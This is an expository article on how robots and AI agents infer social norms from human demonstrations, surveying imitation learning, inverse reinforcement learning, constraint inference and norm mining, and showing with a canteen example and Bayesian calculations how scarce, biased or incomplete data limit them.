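# Data scarcity, bias and incompleteness as limits on learning social norms from human demonstrations

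## Norms, demonstrations and the assumption of representative data

Norm learning from demonstrations is a family of machine learning and robotics techniques for inferring a community's social norms from records of how its members behave. These techniques are needed because most norms are unwritten and vary between workplaces and countries, and no programmer could list them all in advance. In *NormGym*, a test environment for artificial newcomers, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot in a care home that has to find out where it can walk without disturbing the residents and how people line up for snacks. The robot could learn this by watching people, but whether watching is enough depends on how many occasions it observes, who is present, and how much of their reactions it can detect.

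### What a social norm is

A social norm is a community's shared classification of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. Members uphold it through expectations and sanctions, which are others' responses to a violation. A sanction may be an open reprimand, but in *Reading the Room*, a study of how language-model agents pick up group rules, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out that people typically respond more quietly, with silence, avoidance, withdrawal of cooperation or exclusion. These responses often give no information about which rule the offender broke.

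Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Li and colleagues include them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Violations often draw sanctions because of that demand, but a community that never had to punish anyone would still have the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) also points to norms that work without sanctions. The dispute matters for machines because a learner that detects norms only through punishment will miss any norm that people follow without it.

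The two conditions in the definition by Malle and colleagues correspond to an older distinction between the descriptive side of a norm (what people commonly do) and the injunctive side (what they approve of or demand). The two sides usually go together, but demand can persist after compliance starts to decline, and compliance can be high despite weak demand if people benefit from complying anyway. A record of conduct is direct evidence only of the descriptive side.

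The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016), in *Diagnosing Norms*, describes the same two sides as beliefs. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they hold both. The "other people" are a person's reference network, those whose conduct and opinions matter to the choice at hand. In her example, residents of Brazilian favelas punish theft within their own group but not outside it, so an observer who saw only one kind of theft would infer the wrong rule.

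These definitions separate norms from preferences and habits that resemble them. Malle and colleagues count taking milk in coffee as a widespread preference because it is common but nobody expects it of anyone else, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats morning tooth-brushing as a shared habit because most people do it and would continue if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri calls such patterns customs and warns that they may look identical from the outside to patterns that depend on expectations, because the difference lies in people's reasons.

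A legislature can change a law by decision, but nobody has a comparably simple way to change a norm on purpose. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) mentions a case where the two overlap, the rule about which side of the road to drive on, and adds that a norm can influence behaviour without being written into law.

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition rules one out, and a permission leaves the choice open. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, treats these types of norm as separate categories. Malle and colleagues instead propose a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), because communities demand some things more strongly than others and may only frown upon one act but forbid another. A person who meets an obligation usually does something an observer can see, while a person who respects a prohibition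 typically does nothing that could be recorded.

### A newcomer in a canteen

Malle and colleagues mention a familiar example of norm learning, looking around a cafeteria to see whether diners clear their own dishes. Suppose a robot has to do the same in an office canteen, where it is new and fetches lunch for an employee on crutches. Most diners carry their trays to a rack beside the kitchen door when they finish. A few leave their trays on the table, and someone nearby may frown or make a remark. The shortest way from the tables to the rack runs behind the serving counter, but everybody walks around it. The canteen therefore has an obligation (return your tray) and a prohibition (stay out from behind the counter), and the robot knows neither at first.

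A demonstration is a record of what a person did in a situation, with or without the reactions of others. For example, a recording of a diner returning a tray to the rack is a demonstration. If a diner abandons a tray and someone frowns, the recording may or may not include the frown, depending on the equipment. Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and expressions of approval or disapproval. Every demonstration contains some behaviour, but the other kinds of evidence may be absent. Consequences can be informative even when nobody reacts. Returning a tray inconveniences the diner but saves the kitchen staff some work, and behaviour that inconveniences a person but helps others may indicate a norm.

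### Four methods and what they produce

Four families of methods turn demonstrations into something a robot can act on. They differ in what they require and what they produce.

| Method | Record it uses | What the designer supplies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Situations paired with the actions people took | A description of situations and actions | A policy, which gives an action (or the probability of each action) for every situation |
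| Inverse reinforcement learning | Sequences of situations and actions | The possible actions and their effects | A reward function |
| Constraint inference | Sequences from people who respect the constraints | The possible actions, their effects and people's goals | A set of actions or places that are off limits |
| Norm identification | Conduct, often together with sanctions | Usually a format for rules or a list of candidates | Explicit obligations and prohibitions |

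Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each situation. In its simplest form, training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded diners returned their trays, and nothing else in the record distinguishes them. The best-fitting policy then returns the tray with probability 0.9, and a robot that draws its actions from this policy will abandon the tray at about one lunch in ten. The 0.9 estimates how common it is to return a tray. The calculation ignores whether a norm demands it, and treats the ten abandoned trays as examples to copy, just like the ninety returned ones.

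Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Formally, the learner seeks a reward R under which the demonstrators' policy earns at least as much expected total reward as any alternative policy:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | demonstrators' policy] ≥ E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | any other policy]

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Diners in the canteen walk to the rack even though it takes effort, so the learner assigns a tray on the rack a reward that outweighs the effort. The robot can then plan a route to the rack from a table that no recorded diner used, which it could not do by copying recorded actions.

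The drawback is that the reward is a single quantity with no record of where it came from. A personal liking for tidy tables would raise it just as pressure from colleagues would. Malle and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning, without further enrichment, cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community. It also cannot handle norms that apply only to some people. A learner that watched a classroom would conclude that the teacher was breaking the pupils' rules. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, adds that a norm inside a reward function is hard to inspect, so nobody can easily verify that the robot's conduct reflects the intended rule. Some of the work he surveys tries to keep the norms visible. Kasenberg and Scheutz, for instance, write norms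 as logical statements about sequences of events and fit the relative importance of each one to the observed behaviour.

In constraint inference, the learner predicts what a person with only certain goals would do, then looks for predicted actions that are missing from the demonstrations. For example, if diners want to put down their trays and get back to work, and the passage behind the counter would help them do so but none of them uses it, the learner marks the passage as off limits. Li and colleagues, who trace the approach to Scobee and Sastry (2019), describe the demonstrators as experts who abide by the constraints, so the method assumes good conduct. It suits prohibitions, which imitation learning can reproduce only as a gap in the data. It also needs some way to tell a forbidden passage from an impassable one, since diners would avoid a locked gate too. In Li and colleagues' own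 environment, the two are separate because a forbidden move remains physically possible and draws a public sanction afterwards.

Norm identification, also known as norm mining or norm detection, aims to produce explicit rules. Alcaraz reviews about fifteen years of these techniques. Some systems treat a behaviour as a candidate norm once it has occurred more often than a set threshold. Others search logs of agents' actions for signals such as sanctions, or compare their conclusions with those of other agents. Cranefield and colleagues use Bayesian hypothesis testing, which weighs each candidate norm by how well it accounts for the observations. The output is usually a formula of deontic logic. For the canteen, it might be O(return tray | meal finished) and F(pass behind counter), where O marks an obligation, F a prohibition, and the vertical bar introduces the condition.

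A robot with rules in this form can tell the employee on crutches what it has learned. It can also notice when its rules conflict, for example when a delivery blocks the usual route and the rack can be reached only from behind the counter. Malle and colleagues consider this a decisive advantage, because a system that has learned only how to behave has no separate norms that it could recognise as conflicting.

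### The assumption behind all four

Each method relies on its record being a fair sample of the community's conduct. The sample has to include enough situations in which a norm applies. It also has to be representative, with people, occasions and reactions that resemble those the robot will meet at work. Alcaraz singles out this assumption in discussing pipelines for normative agents, systems that both extract norms and act on them. He writes that in many real settings data may be incomplete, biased or unavailable, which limits how practical and robust the methods are. He expects agents that depend on such data to struggle in new environments with normative schemes they have not seen. He also worries that the data come from humans, while people may hold machines to different standards.

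This is a judgement on how researchers have designed their systems. It includes no estimate of how much compliance a learner loses when its data fall short, and it does not apply equally to everything in the survey. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, for example, have designers formalise the moral values themselves. Alcaraz also relies on a version of the assumption in the thesis's chapter on norm avoidance, where an agent deliberately creates an exception to a norm so that it no longer has to comply. He suggests that systems trained on demonstrations should be free of this problem as long as the demonstrators do not behave that way. For his own algorithm, which learns the exceptions to norms from behavioural data, he lists noise and undetected sub-communities with different views of the same norm as future work.

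Malle and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion seven years earlier and gave more reasons for it. Norms depend so heavily on context that observation supplies too few data points for each one. When people obey a prohibition, there is little to observe, and people rarely praise anyone for meeting an obligation. They recommended that designers give a robot a starting set of norms, which it would then update by observing people, receiving instruction and asking for advice.

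The assumption has some merit. People form beliefs about how common a norm is in much the same way as a robot learning from demonstrations, and Malle and colleagues think these beliefs often rest on reasonably representative observation. Someone who has eaten in the canteen for ten years has probably seen a reasonably representative sample of behaviour there, but a robot with two weeks of video may not have.

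### Scarcity, incompleteness, bias and shift

Data scarcity means having too few observations of the situations in which a norm applies. In the canteen, the tray rack fills up perhaps once a month, and diners then stack their trays on a trolley in the corridor. Two weeks of video may show thousands of returned trays but never a full rack, so the total size of a dataset is a poor guide to scarcity.

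Incompleteness means that a kind of evidence is missing from the record. An overhead camera without a microphone records where people and trays go, but not frowns or remarks. The robot could watch this footage for a year and still have no direct evidence that anyone minds an abandoned tray.

Bias is a systematic difference between the recorded behaviour and the norm of the community that the learner will serve. Suppose the engineers filmed during a week when a conference had hired the room, and the guests left their trays on the tables because caterers cleared up after them. The record is plentiful and may even include sound and faces, but it supports a rule that the regular staff reject. Filming the same conference for another week would only make the robot more confident in the wrong rule.

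Even a good set of demonstrations covers particular situations in a particular community, and the robot may have to work outside them. A slightly simplified version of Li and colleagues' notation distinguishes two cases. Let w(n, s, a) equal 1 if norm n permits action a in situation s, and 0 otherwise. In a situation shift, n stays the same, but the learner meets values of s that were absent from the demonstrations. In a norm shift, n changes, so w can change from 1 to 0 for the same action in the same situation.

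In a situation shift, the setting changes but the norm stays the same. If the canteen moves to another floor and a conveyor belt replaces the rack, diners still have to return their trays, but a robot that learned to walk to a certain spot beside the kitchen door now has to work out the purpose of that walk. Li and colleagues create this kind of shift by letting a newcomer learn a norm in one floor plan and then testing the newcomer in another where the same norm applies.

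A norm shift occurs if the company lends the robot to a hospital where cleaners collect all trays for hygiene and object when anyone else handles them. Norms can also shift without a move, because they change over time and, as Wynn and colleagues note, sometimes within a single episode of repeated interaction. When Alcaraz writes of novel environments with unseen normative schemes, he describes a change in both the setting and the norms. On its first day in an unfamiliar canteen, the robot may be unable to tell which has changed. If it sees no rack, the rack may be around the corner, or nobody there may expect diners to return anything.

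## How many observations a norm takes, and when no number is enough

A robot in an unfamiliar canteen gains some evidence about the tray norm from every diner it watches. The amount depends on how differently diners would behave if there were no norm. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply with odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

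odds after an observation = odds before × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the norm exists than if it does not. The starting odds come from the prior, what the learner believes before it observes anything. If the observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

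### Seven trays or forty-four

Suppose the robot starts with a prior of 0.1 that the canteen has a tray norm, or odds of 1 to 9. Its model puts the rate of tray return at 90% under such a norm and 40% without one, since some people like tidy tables. Each returned tray therefore multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Six returns in a row raise the probability of a norm to 0.94, and a seventh raises it to 0.97.

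If diners would return 80% of their trays anyway, the ratio drops to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the robot needs 44 returns in a row to pass 0.95. The number of returns required is

n = ln(target odds / prior odds) / ln(likelihood ratio)

rounded up. The prior has a modest effect because it enters through a logarithm. With the 40% baseline, a robot that starts at 0.01 needs ten returns, and one that starts at 0.5 needs four. A prior of exactly zero is the exception, since no amount of evidence can raise it.

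An unbroken run of returns is a favourable case. If the norm exists but one diner in ten still leaves the tray on the table, the chance of seven returns in a row is 48%, and of 44 in a row only 1%. Each abandoned tray cancels the evidence from a little more than two returns when the baseline is 40%, and from about six when it is 80%. Allowing for abandoned trays, the robot needs to watch nine or ten diners on average at the 40% baseline and about 140 at 80%.

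These figures also assume that the robot has the right baseline. Suppose it expects diners to return 80% of trays when there is no norm, but people in this building return 90% simply because they are tidy. Their behavior then looks the same as it would under a norm, and after about 140 diners the robot is 95% sure of a norm that does not exist. Watching more lunches makes it more confident in the error, because the designer set the 80% figure and the robot never revises it.

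The 90% figure is an assumption too. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, derive such figures from the share of behaviour that ignores the norm, written here as u:

P(observation | norm) = u × P(observation | no norm) + (1 − u) × P(observation | full compliance)

If one diner in six ignores the norm and returns trays at the 40% baseline, while everyone else always complies, 90% of diners return their trays. As the share who ignore the norm, u, grows, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and each observation provides less evidence. Cranefield and Dhiman tested their method on a simulated robot arm that moved blocks according to a hidden rule. The method rated the true rule or an equivalent one as most probable when the rule was ignored in at most a quarter of the task runs. At higher shares, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation.

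### Seven diners or one diner seven times

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the observations are independent. Suppose every diner either always or never returns the tray. After the robot has seen one person return it, six more returns by the same person are certain with or without a norm, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. Seven returns by one diner therefore raise the robot's belief in the norm from 0.1 to 0.2, while one return by each of seven diners raises it to 0.97.

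Real habits are less rigid, and survey statisticians have a formula for observations that are only partly correlated. If each person contributes m observations and ρ is the correlation between one person's acts, then n observations carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a recording of 700 lunches by 35 regulars, 20 lunches each, is equivalent to about 67 independent lunches. The equivalent number similarly falls when colleagues eat together and copy whoever stands up first.

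Another reason to observe many people rather than many acts by one person is that one person's consistency may reflect a personal taste, which a room of strangers is unlikely to share. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people reason this way, treating desires as individual and norms as constraints that everyone in a setting shares. They showed 200 American adults two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and an onlooker, Casey, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops a piece of paper in the street while Darcy watches.

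Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the characters' desires were at the outset, and others how likely the actions would be under various norms and desires. Tan and Ong fed these estimates into several Bayesian models and compared the results with how a separate group judged the norms and desires after learning what the characters did. Belief in the norm fell when someone broke it and rose again when the onlooker objected. The best model overall let norms influence both desires and actions, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with that group's judgments. The correlations were much lower for a model with norms but no desires, at 0.38 for the trays and 0.46 for the litter.

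The tray story gives weaker support for norms as a separate cause. A model with desires alone reached 0.944 there, the same as the model with both desires and norms, but only 0.77 in the littering story. Tan and Ong suggest that prohibitions make the difference between the models clearer because they usually conflict with what a person wants. Many participants were sure of the norms before anyone in the story had acted, so the study could detect a drop in belief more easily than a rise. The results show that people combine evidence from different roles, but each story had only one actor and one onlooker, so the study did not test how belief grows as more diners return their trays.

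### Rare occasions and events that never happen

Only occasions on which the norm applies count toward the required number of observations. Suppose a diner finds the tray rack full on one visit in 200 and has to use the trolley in the corridor. The chance that 200 recorded visits include no such case is (199/200)²⁰⁰, or 37%. The robot needs about 600 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and 1,400 on average to see seven. If the likelihood ratio is so weak that the robot needs 44 cases, the average rises to 8,800 visits. Even these figures are too low, because a full rack affects many diners at the same lunch. Ten recorded cases may all come from one lunch at which everybody followed the first person to the trolley.

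A community has many rare situations, and a robot may need to have seen all of them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the probability of missing any. If each of k situations appears in a demonstration with probability at least p, then N independent demonstrations miss at least one situation with probability at most k(1 − p)ᴺ. N = ln(k/δ)/p demonstrations are enough to keep this risk below δ. For twenty situations that each appear in one demonstration in 200, keeping the risk below 5% takes about 1,200 demonstrations, only twice as many as for a single situation. Halving the frequency of the situations also doubles the number of demonstrations. The bound covers only situations that the demonstrators enter at least occasionally.

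The evidence for a prohibition is often that nobody was seen doing the prohibited thing. If a behaviour never appears in n independent observations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. For example, if nobody walked behind the counter in 300 visits, people could still do so in up to 1% of visits, or up to five times a day in a canteen that serves 500 lunches daily.

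The n in this formula should include only visits on which the passage would have been useful. If it offered a shortcut on just 30 of the 300 visits, the upper limit for such visits is about 10%. The bound also applies only to how often people use the passage, not to why they avoid it.

### Many candidate norms at once

A robot usually has more than one possible norm to consider. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) studied a simulated newcomer that had to choose among 68 candidate norms. The agents in the simulation gather apples, which grow back more slowly when a nearby river is dirty. Three experienced agents follow five norms, such as one that obliges cleaners to clean the river once pollution passes a threshold. The newcomer watches them and assumes that they share the same norms while pursuing their own interests.

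After each step, the newcomer updates its belief in every candidate norm ν separately:

new belief in ν ∝ P(observed actions | situation, ν) × old belief in ν

The newcomer calculates the probability of an action by working out how an agent would plan if ν were the only norm in force. The probability of action a in situation s is proportional to exp(Qᵛ(s, a)), where Qᵛ is the agent's expected long-run reward after that action, minus the penalty for breaking ν. Agents like apples, so when one passes up an apple within reach, that is evidence for a norm against taking it.

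The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. According to Oldenburg and Tan, methods that learn norms by trial and error, without such a model of planning, need millions of steps. One exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. The newcomer's average belief in this norm was only 0.4 at the end. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer tended to take these failures as evidence against the norm.

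The newcomer also inferred many norms that did not exist. Oldenburg and Tan counted a norm as learned when belief in it reached 0.95. After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned an average of 83% of the true norms (recall), but an average of only 32% of the norms it had learned were true (precision). That is roughly four true norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, precision was 6%.

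More observation did not solve this problem. After a quarter of the episode, recall was 0.25 and precision 0.47, which means the newcomer had adopted one or two false norms. Over the remaining steps, it learned most of the true norms but added false ones even faster.

Oldenburg and Tan give two main reasons. First, some patterns arise by accident. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so pollution never exceeded 55%, and the newcomer concluded that it was forbidden to move around when pollution was above that level. Second, the candidate rules overlapped. Conduct that supports a rule about pollution above 30% may also support a rule about pollution above 40%. In the canteen, seeing someone return a tray to a rack with space on a Tuesday would support "return your tray", "return your tray on weekdays" and "return your tray if the rack has space". A learner that weighed the candidates jointly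 could recognise that one of them was enough to explain the conduct, but the newcomer updated each belief separately to save computation.

A prior that favours few and simple norms can counter this tendency. In their block-moving task, Cranefield and Dhiman gave half of the prior probability to "no norm" and divided the rest so that short, general rules received more than long, specific ones. Precision ranged from 0.77 to 0.98, but these figures are not comparable with those of Oldenburg and Tan because they measure how often behaviour that follows the inferred rule also complies with the true one. A wrongly worded rule can therefore still score well.

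Oldenburg and Tan also replaced old agents with inexperienced ones to find out which norms would survive. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because newcomers could learn it from everyone around them. Obligations tied to a particular role tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, because only two of the six agents held each role and there were few examples to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also changed which uncertain norms they followed. This interrupted long tasks and made the examples even rarer.

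### Warning the user that demonstrations are too few

Users would like to know whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations before they put it to work. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, added such a check to constraint inference. The user specifies a confidence level, such as 90%, and the algorithm looks for a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

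For each path through the environment, the algorithm estimates the share of people who would find the path acceptable. It represents its uncertainty about this share with a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters work like counts of acceptable and unacceptable cases. It then uses a cautious value that the true share exceeds with the required confidence, whereas earlier methods used the average of their estimates.

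If we simply count demonstrations and treat every acceptance rate as equally likely at first, ten walks past the coffee machine justify 90% confidence that at least 81% of people accept that route. A hundred walks raise that share to 98%. The actual algorithm uses a neural network to compare each new path with every demonstration, which produces fractional counts.

When demonstrations are scarce, the inferred constraint is strict, and a robot that obeys it avoids many harmless routes and performs poorly. With more demonstrations, the constraint loosens and performance improves. The user sets a minimum level of performance, and if the robot cannot reach it under the inferred constraint, there are too few demonstrations.

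Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. At a confidence level of 70%, the share of runs that violated the true constraint fell below 30% during training for every robot except one that balanced a pendulum. For a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, violations eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, while the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With the number held at 150, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

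These results depend on conditions that a canteen may not meet. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the demonstrators' reward function as given, assumes that demonstrators never make mistakes, and cannot guarantee zero violations. The check also measures whether the robot performs well enough, not whether it has found the right rule. Walking around the counter takes only a few extra seconds, so a robot that mistakenly avoided half the room might still pass. Excess caution protects a robot only against breaking prohibitions, since the robot cannot fulfil an unknown obligation by doing less.

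Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a comparable test for reward functions. The robot keeps a range of rewards that could explain the demonstrations and calculates how much its current policy would lose under each:

loss = (value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy) / (value of the best policy − value of random behaviour)

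The robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident, for example at the 95% level, that its loss is below a chosen limit. In a grid of 25 squares with four features, the upper bound on the loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Redundant or ambiguous demonstrations leave very different rewards plausible, so it keeps asking.

Five or six demonstrations were enough because the designers had told the robot which features could matter. If their list for a canteen included distance and noise but not the tray rack, the robot could become confident and stop asking without ever considering a norm about the tray rack.

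More recent work tries to learn more from each demonstration. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that uncertainty-aware methods still need the learner to explore, which may mean breaking the constraints it is trying to learn. Their method uses safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves, then uses the model to generate similar paths that would have earned more reward, and treats these as probably forbidden. They report that in simulated robot tasks the method produced safer behaviour and needed less data than earlier offline methods. In the main version, the designer still has to supply the reward.

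### When the likelihood ratio is one

Suppose the canteen has two doors and everyone uses the left one. This may be a habit from when the right door used to stick, a convenience because the left door is nearer the lifts, or a prohibition because the kitchen needs the right door for deliveries. All three explanations predict that practically everyone uses the left door, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. Each observation multiplies the odds by 1, so after a year of video the robot still has its prior odds.

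Constraint inference runs into the same problem. In a standard model that Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also use, a demonstrator chooses path τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z if τ is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here r(τ) is the total reward of path τ, β measures how strongly people prefer better paths, and Z is the sum of exp(β r) over all allowed paths. Banning an option removes its paths from Z and makes the remaining paths more probable. If people choose the option with probability q when it is allowed, each person who avoids it gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − q) in favour of a ban.

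If half of the diners would otherwise use the right door, each one who takes the left door doubles the odds that the right door is banned, and eight diners raise the robot's belief in the ban from 0.1 to above 0.95. If only 1% would use the right door, it takes 512 diners. If nobody would, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of diners changes the robot's belief. The ratio can never fall below 1 for an option that nobody chose, so nothing stops a learner that only maximises likelihood from banning everything absent from the record.

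The value of q depends on the goals that the designer attributes to the diners. A designer who forgets the lifts might assume that the two doors are equally attractive, and the robot would infer a ban after eight people. A designer who includes them might set q close to zero, and the robot would miss a real ban. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint. This makes the problem solvable, but if the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred constraint can be wrong too.

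Inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward itself, and many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because every policy then earns the same. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies. So does adding a constant to the reward at every step, provided all policies run for the same number of steps. Trinh and colleagues note that rewards that differ in these ways are equivalent, so they express the robot's loss as a proportion.

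A less obvious transformation adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation and γ is the discount factor. Over an endless sequence of steps, the additions cancel except for the starting term:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The total is the same for all policies that start in the same place, if Φ is bounded. For example, the designer could reward each step towards the tray rack and penalise each step away from it without changing which policy is best.

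Rescaling a reward or adding such terms does no harm, because the robot would behave the same way in another building too. The ambiguity about the doors matters because the explanations predict the same behaviour only while the building and the diners' goals stay the same. If the company moves the lifts to the other side, a robot that learned to minimise walking will switch to the right door, but one that learned a ban will not.

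The way to separate the explanations is to observe people under conditions where they predict different behaviour:

| Change | Habit | Convenience | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lifts move to the right side | Most people keep using the left door at first | People switch to the right door | People keep using the left door |
| New employees arrive who know about any ban | They use both doors | They use the left door | They use the left door |
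| Repairs make the left door slow to use | People gradually switch to the right door | People switch to the right door | Most people wait |

No single row cleanly separates convenience, habit and prohibition. If people keep using the left door after the lifts are moved, that rules out convenience, but habit and prohibition may look alike for weeks. New employees have not formed a habit, so their choices help separate those two. Others' reactions to someone who uses the right door would also help, if the record includes them.

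A few observations of diners who now have a shorter walk through the right door can be more informative than a year of ordinary lunches. Suppose these diners would still use the left door 10% of the time if they were choosing for convenience, and 95% of the time if the right door were prohibited. Seeing one diner use the left door then multiplies the odds of a prohibition over convenience by 9.5, and seeing two do so independently multiplies them by about 90.

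*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses varied goals. For a single task, the learner trains a policy to maximise reward under its current constraint, and trains the constraint to distinguish the places this policy visits from those the expert visits. With several tasks, it looks for one constraint that fits all of them. A spot that people avoid on the way to the lifts, the car park and the courtyard is more likely to be off limits than one they avoid on a single route.

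The learner can also choose the goals. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds the part of a constraint's boundary it is most uncertain about, then asks for demonstrations with start and end points that force the demonstrator to pass close to it. For three obstacle shapes and a simulated wheeled vehicle, the algorithm correctly classified between 99.6% and 100% of test points, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for randomly chosen start and end points. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. The constraints were obstacles in space and the demonstrators minimised a known cost function, so the comparison shows that well-chosen goals help under much simpler conditions than a social setting.

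Variation among the demonstrators also matters. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers a backward reachable tube, the larger set of situations from which a violation is no longer avoidable, rather than the forbidden set itself. Someone pushing a heavy trolley towards the counter has to brake early, so a learner that watches only trolleys will treat a strip of floor in front of the counter as forbidden. Demonstrations by people on foot, who can stop at once, would show that the strip is allowed.

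*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a theoretical result about how many different demonstrators a learner needs. The result covers all reward functions under which the expert's behaviour would fall short of the best possible by at least a fixed margin. If, for each of these functions, some demonstrator's behaviour meets a certain condition for ruling it out, then a finite number of demonstrators is enough to rule them all out. The result does not specify how large that number is, and it depends on suitable demonstrators being available. Recordings of diners cannot show whether the right-hand door is forbidden if no diner ever has a reason to use it, but a robot that collects meals from the kitchen may have a reason to use it on its first day.

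## What is lost when violations, reactions or context go unrecorded

If a cook tells a robot off for opening the canteen's right-hand door to collect a meal, the robot learns more about that door than it could from a year of watching diners. Recordings of ordinary lunches often lack such a reprimand, perhaps because nobody broke the rule on camera or because the microphone was off when somebody did. They may also leave out a circumstance, such as a delivery, that explains why people behaved differently that day. How much a gap matters depends on the method, since some methods start from people's reactions and others from their compliance.

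### Working backwards from a sanction

Sanction-based norm mining looks for whatever provoked a reaction. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, illustrate it with a simulated park where agents walk around, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents object to littering and respond by yelling or shaking their heads. A newcomer who sees this knows that somebody did something wrong, but not what it was. It proceeds as follows:

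1. It stores recent events, along with who was responsible, and flags those it recognises as sanctions.
2. For each sanction, it extracts the last few things the offender did, for example the last three.
3. It discards events that are too common to be a likely cause. In the park, this removes walking.
4. It counts how often each remaining event or sequence of events came before a sanction. Those above a threshold become candidate norms.
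5. It asks another agent nearby whether a candidate is really a norm, and adopts it if the answer is yes.

In the worked example, the newcomer has seen ten sanctions. Once it discards walking, eating, littering and the sequence "eat, then litter" each appear before all ten, and "litter, then eat" appears before five. A threshold of 50% therefore leaves four candidates. The newcomer cannot tell from the counts whether people object to the eating or the littering, so it has to ask.

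A stricter threshold can leave an agent with only a false norm. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of whom punished littering, one agent recorded eating before every sanction but littering before only half of them. At a threshold of 100%, its only candidate was a ban on eating. The many occasions when somebody ate and nobody objected would have exposed the mistake, but step 4 counts only events that came before a sanction.

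A robot that learns norms from sanctions gets little data where nearly everyone complies. Suppose one diner in 100 abandons a tray, and one in five of these cases draws a reaction that the equipment records. The robot then observes one usable sanction per 500 lunches on average, so it needs about 5,000 lunches to observe ten. If only one diner in 1,000 abandons a tray, it needs about 50,000.

High compliance can lead a learner to delete a norm it already knows. Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents recheck their norms at regular intervals and delete any for which they no longer find sanctions. When the punishers moved to another part of the simulated world, the agents left behind could no longer recognise the norm. This method would treat a canteen where everyone returns their trays the same as one where nobody minds abandoned trays, because neither has sanctions.

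Obligations are harder to mine than prohibitions because the violation is a failure to act. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest looking for an event that is missing before the sanction, such as a payment. A separate algorithm from the same group, which Alcaraz includes in his survey, does this. The search is difficult without some idea of what people expect, because a diner who gets a frown for not returning a tray has also not done countless other things.

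The method also assumes that the newcomer can recognise a sanction, which Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. Yelling is easy to recognise, but silence and avoidance are much harder. A speeding fine may arrive days after the offence, when the offence is no longer in the newcomer's memory.

### Working from what people avoid

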